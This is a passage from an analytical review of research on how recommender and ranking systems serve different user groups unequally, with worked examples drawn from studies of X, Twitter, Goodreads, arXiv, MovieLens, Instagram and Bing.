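| Standard deviation of the noise | Minority users served correctly | Majority users served correctly | All users shown minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% | 16% |
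| 1 | 19% | 97% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Haupt proves that more noise of this kind never helps the minority. It hurts the majority only slightly, and the majority's results then recover as the platform stops trying to tell the groups apart.

Haupt also states a broader theorem about symmetric noise, which affects both groups in the same way. According to the theorem, the share of users who see minority content can never exceed the minority's share of the population. The signal that is right 90% of the time is a counterexample, because the platform shows minority content to 26% of users when the minority is 20% of the population. The proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Haupt's second theorem, about which combinations of utility are possible, relies on the same result.

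The weaker claim that symmetric noise can never leave the minority better served than the majority is true. Each signal that leads the platform to show minority content has an opposite signal that leads it to show majority content. Majority users produce the opposite signal exactly as often as minority users produce the original, so the platform shows majority users the right content at least as often as it does minority users.

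If the noise affects the groups differently, a minority whose members are easy to recognise can do better than the majority. Suppose every member of a jazz-loving minority follows a particular radio station, as do slightly less than a quarter of the majority. Just over half of the station's followers are then jazz lovers, so the platform recommends jazz to all the followers. The minority always gets the right music, while the majority gets it only about 75% of the time. Nearly 40% of users hear jazz, close to the maximum of twice the minority's share of the population, which Haupt proves.

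### Strong and weak patterns

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from what similar people liked. A common method puts all ratings in a table, with a row per user and a column per item, and approximates the table with a small number of patterns. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, examine what happens to a minority when the approximation leaves out the weaker patterns. Their model counts likes, comments and views as ratings.

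Suppose 80 users rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and 20 users do the opposite. The strength of each group's rating pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$ for the majority and $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ for the minority. If the platform keeps only patterns stronger than 5, it predicts that the minority will rate both books 0 and shows them the more popular one.

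Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the two groups like entirely different items, and the cut-off lies between the strengths of the two groups' patterns, the system recommends every majority user their favourite item and every minority user an item they do not like at all.

A pattern's strength depends on both the group's size and how active its members are. If the 20 minority users interacted with their book twice as much, giving it a rating of 2, their pattern would be as strong as the majority's, because $\sqrt{20 \times 2^2} = \sqrt{80}$. In this example, doubling each member's activity strengthens a group's pattern as much as quadrupling the group's size.

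Some users try to exploit this. In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 people said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others see. In the example, if 20 majority users rated the niche book 0.8, the weaker pattern's strength would rise to 5.3, so the platform would keep that pattern and recommend everyone their favourite book. But if all 80 majority users rated the niche book 0.9, the two patterns would merge and the platform would recommend the niche book to everyone.

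The researchers simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers review books, and a language model they trained to recommend books. Before the campaign, the model mostly recommended popular books, even to readers who preferred niche ones. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for the niche readers it was meant to help and barely changed overall accuracy. However, 80% of the readers mainly interested in the most popular books had to take part, which is unlikely in practice.

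### Users who like and share the most

Very active users have a more direct influence when a site ranks items by popularity. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this with political news in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They showed 432 people in the United States lists of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it on social media. Those on the extreme left said they would like or share about 50% of the articles they clicked on, compared with about 47% for those on the extreme right and 30–40% for moderates and people in the centre.

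If a site's popularity score adds 1 point for a click and another 100 for a like or share, someone who likes or shares half of what they click on adds an average of 51 points per click, while someone who does so 35% of the time adds 36. The more active person therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence on the ranking per click.

In another experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues compared two systems in which the choices of 1,534 participants updated the rankings that later participants saw. One used a single ranking for everyone and counted only clicks. The other had separate rankings for left, centre and right, and added 100 points for a like or share. Under the second system, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and about 15–20% less on centrist ones. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 in the shared ranking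 and 3.2 in the ranking for right-leaning participants, while centrist articles went from 2.4 to 5.5.

The two systems differed in two ways, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from rewarding likes and shares. Separate rankings would favour each side's own articles even without that reward. In the researchers' simulations, both changes made clicks more extreme and more polarised, but separating the rankings had the larger effect.

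The clicks of participants in the centre, whose ranking depended only on one another's choices, did not change significantly. The experiment therefore suggests that very active users influence what more moderate users on their own side see. The simulations provide the evidence that they can also influence a ranking shared by everyone. The researchers did not measure utility, so it is unclear whether moderate users who clicked on more extreme articles were worse off.

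Active users do not always favour the mainstream or the extremes. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) analysed data on visits to places and on reviews of businesses and books. They called users niche if the items they chose were less popular, on average, than those the typical user chose.

| Users with niche tastes | Share of users | Share of interactions |
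|---|---|---|
| More active | 23–26% | 38–45% |
| Less active | 24–27% | 10–13% |

Liu and colleagues tested whose data was most useful by training a model on a random sample of users, adding more users from one group at a time, and measuring the improvement for the original sample. Adding active niche users improved overall results the most in all three datasets, and results for niche users the most in two. Less active people with unusual tastes can therefore benefit from sharing a platform with more active ones. The benefit depends on how similar their tastes are, and two people who both like obscure books may not like the same ones.

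Active users also give the platform more information about themselves. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a system for the feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. The system saves items that scored highly for a user but never appeared in their feed, and uses them for later recommendations. A measure of how much this helped people discover new product categories rose by 8.91 percentage points among the most active users, by 1.51 and 0.47 points in the next two groups, and not at all among the least active, who had few saved items. The developers consider discovery a lower priority for the least active users, so they leave those users to other parts of the system. As with Pinterest's history-based retrieval, an average improvement can come mostly from gains among people who already use the service heavily.

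### Who has to see the unpopular items

Platforms sometimes guarantee every item some exposure, to be fair to whoever makes or sells it. Some users then see items they would not have chosen. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) explains why these may be the users the platform knows least about.

In their model, the platform shows each user one item, chosen at random with probabilities that the platform sets. It measures a user's utility as a fraction of what their favourite item would give them, and an item's utility as a fraction of what it would get if every user saw it. The platform makes the worst-off user as well off as possible, provided the worst-off item gets at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest utility that the platform could guarantee to every item. This condition has no effect at $\gamma = 0$ and is strictest at $\gamma =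 1$.

In a hypothetical example, theorists value three scientific papers at 1, 0.1 and 0.02, and experimenters value them at 0.02, 0.1 and 1. Known theorists and known experimenters each make up 40% of users. The other 20% are new users, half of them theorists and half experimenters, but the platform does not know which are which. It therefore estimates that every new user has the average tastes of the two groups and would value the papers at 0.51, 0.1 and 0.51.

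Paper 2 is nobody's favourite, but the platform must show it to someone. Showing it to a theorist takes away a reader worth 1 from paper 1, while showing it to a new user takes away a reader who seems to be worth only 0.51 from paper 1 or paper 3. Under the strictest condition, the platform shows paper 2 to new users every time, although each of them would value another paper ten times as much.

| Policy | Utility of known users | Utility of new users |
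|---|---|---|
| No guarantee for papers | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Strictest guarantee | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Strictest guarantee, everyone's tastes known | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Trying to protect the worst-off user does not help, because only one policy meets the strictest guarantee for items. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, wrong estimates reduce the worst-off user's utility by at most half when there is no guarantee for items, but can remove almost all of it under the strictest guarantee.

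They also prove that guarantees reduce users' utility less when tastes are diverse. In a population split evenly between theorists and experimenters, papers 1 and 3 both have willing readers. If nearly everyone is a theorist, the recommender has to show paper 3 to some theorists to meet the guarantee.

To test these results, the researchers built a recommender for arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. They estimated how much a computer scientist would value each new paper in 2020 by how closely its text matched the scientist's earlier papers. These scores helped predict which papers the scientists later cited. In samples of 500 scientists and 200 papers, guaranteeing exposure reduced the worst-off scientist's utility only slightly until $\gamma$ reached about 0.9, after which the loss grew steeply. The loss was larger among scientists with similar interests, as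 the theory predicts.

The researchers then treated a random 10% of the scientists as new users. The worst-off scientist's utility fell sharply even without a guarantee for papers, and adding one did not increase the average loss from wrong estimates. The severe harm that the theorem allows did not appear in this data. But the test tracked only the worst-off scientist in each sample. With 50 scientists of unknown tastes, at least one was likely to get a very poor match even without a guarantee, so the test cannot show whether a guarantee harms the typical new user.

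### Women and older film viewers

If pooled data favours large groups, smaller ones should get recommendations that match their tastes less well. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, tested this on MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings in which women and older people are minorities. They measured miscalibration, which here means a mismatch between the genres in a person's history and those in their recommendations, and has nothing to do with the accuracy of predicted probabilities. If $p(c)$ is genre $c$'s share of the films that the person liked and $q(c)$ is its share of the recommendations, miscalibration is

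$$\sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

It is zero if the shares match. For someone whose history is 70% drama and 30% action, it is 0.08 if the recommendations are half drama and half action, and 0.34 if they are 30% drama and 70% action.

Average miscalibration across five algorithms was significantly higher for women than for men and for older users than for younger ones. The algorithms also tended to exaggerate users' interest in genres that the majority liked, such as action and thrillers. These results show a mismatch with users' past behaviour, which does not necessarily mean lower utility.

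Other work offers some support for the idea that learning from pooled data favours the largest and most active groups. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024), which summarises studies from 2020 to 2022, reports that all but one of the personalised music algorithms in one study intensified popularity bias for women. Users with tastes outside the mainstream also got less accurate recommendations. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that every book recommender it tested favoured popular books whatever the reader's history, and that specialists who read less popular books were among the worst affected.

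Ahn and Lin tried to correct the imbalance by duplicating some of the training ratings from users whose recommendations were closer to the average than their own tastes were. Accuracy rose slightly for four of the five algorithms and fell for the most complex one, a neural network. But miscalibration rose for three of the five, including the neural network. Duplicating a user's ratings gives those ratings more weight in training but adds no new information about what the user likes.

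## What audits of live platforms have found about different groups

The MovieLens results show how algorithms perform for different groups when researchers run them on public data, but a company's own recommender may behave differently. To test this, outsiders recruit people who use the site, use a browser extension to record what it shows them, and ask them what they care about or want to see. Two audits of X, one from when it was still called Twitter, did this with several hundred users each. The evidence about people with ADHD and about teenagers is weaker because it comes from surveys of how people felt.

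### What users of X value and what X shows them

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. The researchers recruited active users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

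The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and the security of society. Participants filled in a survey about their own values, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how expressing a value affected a post's chance of moving from followed accounts into the For You feed, an effect they call amplification. Because they looked only at posts from followed accounts, the results do not depend on which strangers' posts X added.

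X amplified conservation values most (a coefficient of 0.133), especially rule-following, societal security and tradition. It slightly amplified openness to change (0.034). It demoted self-enhancement (−0.036), which includes achievement and power, and self-transcendence (−0.054), which includes caring for others and protecting nature.

To see whose values these were, the researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each user, ranked them again by how much X amplified them, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks and $n$ is the number of values, the correlation is

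$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, with a shorter list of four values, a user might rank them caring, nature, tradition, rules, while the feed ranks them tradition, rules, caring, nature. Each value's two ranks differ by two places, so the squared differences add up to 16 and the correlation is −0.6.

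| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X amplified, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |

Democrats and Republicans are equally good at following accounts that share their values. On average, X's ranking then works against those values, more so for Democrats. In the preregistered replication, the ranking slightly favoured Republicans' values. The difference between the parties was highly significant both times. Users noticed the difference but overestimated how well the feed suited them.

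These correlations are small. Given two values picked at random, the feed favours the one that matters more to the user roughly 42% of the time for Democrats and 49% of the time for Republicans. A feed that took no account of values would do so 50% of the time, and the accounts people follow do so about 60% of the time.

The correlation also depends only on the order of the values, not on how strongly X amplifies them. If every coefficient were ten times smaller, the correlation would still be −0.229, though the For You feed would hardly differ from a random sample of the same posts. The correlation therefore can't be converted into an amount of lost utility. People's values also don't translate directly into which posts they want to see. Someone who puts caring first may open X for the football scores, and someone who cares little about tradition may enjoy reading about it.

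The comparison between the parties is more robust to this second problem, which could produce the gap only if Democrats and Republicans differed in how they connect their values with their reading. But X could serve Republicans better even if it ranks posts identically for everyone, as the job site did when it showed everybody job A. Epstein and colleagues describe one amplification coefficient for each value, which they compare with each person's ranking of the values. If the coefficients are the same for both parties, the whole gap comes from the parties' different values.

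### A loop through replies

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from replies. Their extension also recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after it collected their feeds, and the researchers compared the values in the posts participants acted on with the participants' own values.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
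| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People repost and like posts that agree with their values. They also reply to posts that don't, and Democrats reply slightly more to posts that go against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would supply about two thirds of the points if all other engagement were likes. With the weights of August 2026, when a reply was worth ten likes, they would supply 42%.

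The proposed loop begins when a user replies to a post that annoys them. X's model then predicts that they are more likely to reply to similar posts. Because the ranking gives weight to predicted replies, those posts move up the feed, where the user sees more of them and replies to some.

Suppose a platform ranks posts by predicted engagement and counts a reply as 27 likes. One user has a 5% chance of liking an ally's post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an opponent's post, the chances are 1% and 2%. Per hundred views, the ally's post scores 5 + 27 = 32 and the opponent's scores 1 + 54 = 55. A second user has the same tastes but is not provoked into replying, and so has a 1% chance of replying to either post. For this user, the ally's post scores 32 and the opponent's scores 28. Both users prefer the ally's post, but the platform ranks the opponent's post higher for the first user.

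X predicted the first user's behaviour correctly but misjudged the value of a reply. Giving replies less weight, even for this user alone, would also penalise friendly replies.

The evidence for this loop is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The extension recorded what 1,023 people viewed, but the engagement data contain only 961 events from 149 of them. If 6.8% of those events were replies, there were about 65 replies from both parties combined. Epstein and colleagues say their findings fit the theory, which still needs a causal test and more data.

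Some accounts of the study claim more than its data support. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university where much of the work took place, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table above shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than 90% of the engagement.

### Too many conservative posts?

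The gap could also exist because X has more right-wing content overall, or because Democrats engage more often with posts they disagree with. Epstein suggested both possibilities to 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but did not want to guess which was correct.

The audit offers some support for the first idea. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies from all X users expressed values closer to those of Republicans. The researchers think posts expressing Republican values account for most of the engagement on the platform.

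A shortage of suitable posts for Democrats would not explain the data well, though. The researchers measured amplification among posts from the accounts each person followed, and these posts matched Democrats' values as closely as Republicans'. Democrats had suitable posts in their Following feeds, but X's ranking favoured others.

The platform-wide supply could still have affected the ranking indirectly, because X's models learn from everyone's behaviour. If posts about tradition and security attract the most engagement overall, the models may overestimate how much a particular Democrat will engage with them. Pooled data produces this kind of prediction error for people with less common tastes, and changing the weight on replies would not correct it.

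Data on Democrats who never reply would help separate the two explanations. If each person's own replies drive the loop, these users' feeds should suit them about as well as feeds suit Republicans who never reply. If the cause is pooled learning, their feeds should suit them no better than feeds suit Democrats who argue every day. A single day of records is too short to identify these users, because someone who didn't reply that day may have replied throughout the previous month.

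### X changes its reply prediction

The best evidence that replies were a problem comes from X itself. After the study came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had favoured replies and wrote that this was no longer true. 404 Media reported that he also said the "largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same, so it boosted friends' posts fifteenfold in July. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, had reported a change in favour of mutual followers, people who follow each other, on 13 July.

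Bier's statement supports the first half of Epstein and colleagues' theory, that replies steer people towards posts that anger them, but it is not evidence either way on whether this happens more to Democrats. He also wrote that the change had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data and did not explain how X had measured ragebait. The audit cannot confirm this reduction because its data are from almost two years earlier.

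In the invented example, where a reply is worth ten likes, the ally's post scores 5 + 10 = 15 for the argumentative user and the opponent's post scores 1 + 20 = 21. If the ally is a friend who follows the user back, a fifteenfold boost to the reply part of the score raises the ally's total to 5 + 150 = 155, and the ally's post ranks higher. If the ally is a journalist who doesn't follow the user back, the score stays at 15 and the opponent's post still ranks higher. The benefit therefore depends on having mutual followers who post. People who use X mainly to follow public figures, and newcomers who know nobody there, would gain least.

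X has continued to adjust how it counts replies. According to Mick, a predicted reply between mutual followers was worth 20 points in early December, or about 28 likes. Mick also found a rule called "negativity", built but switched off, that would cut a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more clicks on links than usual. Epstein and colleagues found that reposting was the action that agreed best with people's values, so the rule could bury posts that people are glad to pass on. However, they also found that platform-wide likes and reposts agreed less well with participants' values than participants' own did, so a high overall repost rate may still be a bad sign for a particular reader.

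Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* ("X users are engaging more and more", 6 December 2026) cites an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that the time Americans spend on X had risen by almost 40% since around July, while time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok stayed about the same. The number of daily users was fairly stable until November, when it rose by about 8%. The timing fits the change to replies, but also the football World Cup and the American elections, and the analyst did not rule out a fault in the data. Even if the change to replies was the cause, the extra time would not show that users were better off.

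### What Twitter users said they wanted

The earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, covering the page so they could not read them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets when they used Twitter.

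The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier but less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test their algorithms for whether people come back.

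Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm to the newest tweets, a small gain given how much data the algorithm uses. For political tweets, however, they preferred the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so it was a clear success by the measure companies usually use.

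Participants may have wanted the angry tweets and been unwilling to admit it, but this objection is weaker here than for the Facebook audits by Agan and colleagues, because participants answered an online survey with no interviewer watching. They were also willing to say that they wanted the algorithm's tweets overall, which is hard to square with the objection. Some may have answered carelessly because they were tired, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Carelessness would usually add noise and make differences harder to find.

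The two audits differ in what they found about party. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm had significant effects on partisanship, hostility and feelings about opponents for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Left-leaning users, however, did not feel significantly better about their own side. The algorithm therefore affected both groups, but not necessarily equally, because two effects can both be significant even when one is twice the size of the other. The sample also had a higher share of Democrats than Twitter as a whole (56%, against 43% in a 2020 national survey) and a higher share of people under 35.

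The findings of Milli and colleagues do not contradict the gap that Epstein and colleagues found, because Epstein's team measured agreement with people's values, whereas Milli's measured hostility and anger. More than a year and a half also passed between the two sets of data, and Twitter changed a great deal in that time.

A separate experiment suggests that Democrats and Republicans may want different remedies. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) tested feeds that reduced content expressing anti-democratic attitudes by moving such posts down or removing them. Democrats were significantly more satisfied with both versions than with a feed ranked by engagement. Republicans were more satisfied when the posts were removed, but moving the posts down made no significant difference to their satisfaction (p = 0.79). The researchers built these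 feeds for the experiment, so the results do not show how either party fares on a live platform.

### Ranking tweets by people's answers

Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked tweets by that person's answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. They then built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, breaking ties at random.

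Because this timeline was built from users' own answers, it was bound to do well on what they wanted, so the findings about its content are more useful. Authors expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than in the engagement-based timeline. Readers' feelings changed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. After reading, people's opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from opinions after reading the engagement-based timeline. A feed that is more pleasant for its reader may therefore not improve relations between the parties.

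Agan and colleagues had found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking posts by people's ratings would have shown them more posts from other racial or religious groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, whereas the racial and religious bias on Facebook may come from quick reactions that people would not endorse. If this is right, whether using stated preferences increases or reduces contact between groups depends on the groups involved.

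By the definition of utility used for the job site, a reader who does not want opponents' tweets is better off without them. Losing these tweets may still harm the reader's understanding of other people, or society, but weights based only on the reader's wishes would not account for that harm.

Breaking ties differently avoided much of the problem. Users' answers gave each tweet one of only three possible scores, so many tweets tied. Suppose someone wants 7 of the 20 tweets, is indifferent to 8 and does not want 5. The 7 wanted tweets take the first places in the timeline, and any 3 of the 8 can fill the remaining 3 places without changing the total score. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, the timeline contained much less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side.

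The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had already chosen about half of it for engagement. A platform has millions of tweets to choose from, and people might welcome polite ones from opponents if they saw any. The platform would also have to predict what people want, since it can't survey them about every tweet, and its predictions would be less accurate than the survey answers used here.

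### People with ADHD and teenagers who feel bad about their bodies

Most of the evidence on non-political groups is about how people feel after using a platform. In *Quantifying the Engagement Trap*, Misirlic, Mayr and Lex (2026) surveyed 302 people, with and without ADHD, about recommendations on short-video platforms. Both groups found the videos similarly relevant to their interests, but participants with ADHD reported significantly more regret afterwards, more emotional distress and more "time blindness" (difficulty noticing how much time has passed).

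A press release from the researchers' university, published by idw as *Neue Studie* ("New study"), adds that participants with ADHD often stayed much longer than they had intended. They also tended to feel that the time had not been worthwhile and had displaced things they had planned to do. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon had similarly concluded from six interviews with people who have ADHD that personalised recommendations make it harder for them to regulate their behaviour, with consequences for their relationships.

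This is close to what the model of the steady and impulsive groups predicts. A company that checked only relevance would conclude that it was serving the groups equally well.

The survey cannot show that the recommender caused the difference, because people with ADHD might report more regret after many activities and lose track of time during them. For example, they might rate their regret at 4.5 out of 7 after short videos, while other people rate theirs at 3.5. If each group gave the same rating after an evening of television, the recommender would have added nothing to the gap. If the ratings after television were 3.7 and 3.5, the recommender would account for most of the gap. Comparing short videos with television, or running an experiment with two different feeds, would give much better evidence than a survey of short videos alone.

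New serving weights may also be the wrong remedy. Participants were interested in a fixed limit on videos per session and a permanent on-screen clock, neither of which changes the ranking. Regulators have also looked beyond ranking. In 2026 the European Commission reached preliminary findings that TikTok, and later Instagram and Facebook, had broken EU law through addictive design. According to idw, the Commission's concerns include endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as personalised recommendations.

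In a study that Reuters reported in October 2025, Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined samples of the content they had seen there over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the sampled content was what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that dwell on or judge people's bodies, compared with 3.3% for the rest.

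If every teenager saw the same number of posts, the overall average would be about 4.7%. That is much closer to the majority's figure, so a company that monitored only the average would have little warning of what the smaller group was seeing.

Meta's researchers said they could not determine causation. Instagram may have made some teenagers feel worse by showing them these posts, or teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for them. In the second case, the recommender could still be at fault if it treated a few anxious searches as evidence of a lasting preference for such posts. To establish that, researchers would need to compare what the teenagers saw with what the accounts they followed had posted, as Epstein and colleagues did, and ask the teenagers whether they wanted to see what they were shown.

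### Which studies isolate misspecification

Unequal experience is evidence of misspecification when a study measures what people value separately from their engagement and finds that the platform passed over something they would have valued more. The audit by Milli and colleagues meets both conditions, because people rated each tweet and the tweets they preferred were available. The shortfall in political tweets is therefore real if one accepts their answers, but Milli and colleagues did not compare its size between groups.

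Epstein and colleagues compared groups, but used a weaker measure of the posts' value to users. They show that X's ranking of the posts available to each person agreed less with Democrats' values than with Republicans'. How much worse off this made Democrats is unknown, because nobody asked them about the posts.

The ADHD survey and Meta's study show only that groups had unequal experiences. Neither compared people's feeds with other feeds the platform could have offered, so neither shows whether different recommendations would have helped. Both are still useful because a group that regularly regrets its time on a platform is worth investigating, and the political audits would have missed both groups.

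None of these studies can separate wrong weights from wrong predictions, because outsiders see only the finished feed. If Twitter's algorithm showed people political tweets they did not want, it may have given replies too much weight, or it may have overestimated how often people would like or share such tweets. The company can test this by changing one weight for a random half of its users, leaving the prediction models alone, and asking both halves what they think of their feeds. X came close to this in July 2026 when it changed how much replies from friends count, but it has not published what users thought of the change or whether Democrats and Republicans gained equally.

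## How to measure utility across groups

A survey of both halves would show whether the change helped users overall. It is harder to tell whether the change helped one group more than another, and the clicks and session lengths that companies already record are a poor guide. If older people read more slowly, they spend longer on every page, whether or not it is useful. A site that counts thirty seconds of reading as a success will then overestimate how well it serves them. Groups also look for different things. Someone who types a bank's name into a search engine is easier to satisfy than someone planning for retirement, so a group that makes more easy searches will look better served even if the engine treats everyone alike.

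### Comparing searches on Bing

Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, tried three ways of allowing for these differences. They used two weeks of data from February 2016, covering 32 million views of Bing results pages by 4 million American users. Of these users, 45% were aged 55 to 74, 41% were 35 to 54, 13% were 18 to 34, and under 1% were younger.

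One study of web search used four measures of satisfaction: how often people reworded a search (which suggests dissatisfaction), how many results they clicked on, how many of those they viewed for more than 30 seconds, and a score that a model calculates from the outcome of the search and the effort it took. Older users did much better on all four, while men and women hardly differed. But the age groups also searched for different things. 30% of older users searched for a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users, and younger users were more likely to make rare searches, which are harder to answer.

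*Context matching* compares people in nearly identical situations. The researchers kept only searches aimed at reaching a specific website, and only those that each group had made at least ten times. For each search, they found the result on which people most often ended successfully and dropped everyone who ended on a different one. They then kept only cases where the first eight results were the same. This left 1.2 million page views, under 4% of the data. The differences between age groups shrank greatly, and men and women still showed no visible difference.

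The raw age differences therefore came largely from what people were searching for. But the filters also remove much of what an auditor would want to find, because they drop anyone who gave up without a successful click and anyone to whom Bing showed a different and perhaps worse page. Two groups can look equally satisfied when the comparison includes only satisfied people.

The *hierarchical model* keeps every kind of search and allows for topic and difficulty statistically. If $Y_i$ is one of the four measures for page view $i$, and $X_i$ is the difficulty of the search, then

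$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i]=h\big(b_{agt}+m_{agt}X_i\big)$$

where $h$ keeps the prediction within the measure's range. The starting level $b$ and the slope $m$ can differ for every combination of age $a$, gender $g$ and topic $t$. Some combinations have few searches, so a second level of the model builds each $b$ and $m$ from separate effects of age, gender and topic, plus an adjustment for the combination. To estimate difficulty, the researchers ranked searches within each group and averaged the ranks, so that no group's habits determined which searches counted as hard.

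With topic and difficulty held constant, gender had little effect. Older users still did slightly better, and their lead in long clicks was larger for harder searches. However, the model cannot control for intent. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who both search for "pension" may want different pages.

*Pairwise comparison* takes two people who made the same search and judges which of them was more satisfied, without estimating each group's satisfaction. If only one reworded the search, the other counts as more satisfied. Otherwise, one must exceed the other by a wide margin on the satisfaction score or on long clicks. The researchers set the margins at 2.5 times the largest demographic effect they had estimated with the hierarchical model, so that habits alone were unlikely to explain the result. A man from the oldest group did better than a woman from the youngest in 56% of pairs, where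 50% would mean no difference, and a man from the youngest group did better than a woman from the oldest in 44%. When both were in the oldest group, the man did better in 54% of pairs, so there may be a small gender difference at that age, although the researchers found little effect of gender overall.

Mehrotra and colleagues doubted that older users were really more satisfied. They found a similar pattern for a rival search engine in 2011 data that recorded only clicks. Because the two companies had developed their engines independently, the researchers thought the pattern was more likely to come from differences between people than from differences in service. This inference is unsafe because both engines could serve older people better if both learned from clicks made mostly by older people.

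None of the three methods would detect the gap on the job site where everyone sees job A, because they rely on behaviour and both groups behave alike there.

### Testing recommenders on hidden history

Researchers without access to a live site usually hide part of each person's history and test whether a recommender can find it. A common score, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit for hidden items near the top. If $H$ is the set of hidden items and $r_i$ is the position of item $i$ in the recommendations, its simplest form is

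$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i\in H}1/\log_2(1+r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{|H|}1/\log_2(1+j)}$$

The denominator is the highest possible total. With one hidden film, the score is 1 if the film is ranked first, 0.5 if it is ranked third and 0.33 if it is ranked seventh.

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, ran this test on data from the music service Last.fm and on MovieLens 1M. Recommendations had higher NDCG for men than for women in both datasets, but the gender difference was not significant in either dataset under a score that counts only the position of the first hidden item found. On Last.fm, accuracy also fell steadily with age across age groups of about equal size. It was higher for countries with more users in the data, but did not follow countries' wealth.

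The researchers then trained a model to predict each user's NDCG. The best predictor was how much the person had used the service, followed by how popular their tastes were. Age and gender were weaker predictors. However, 24% of listeners aged 34 or over were in the lowest of seven usage levels, compared with 11% of those aged 18 or under, so low usage may explain part of the age gap. Neophytou and colleagues point out that poor recommendations may also cause people to use a service less.

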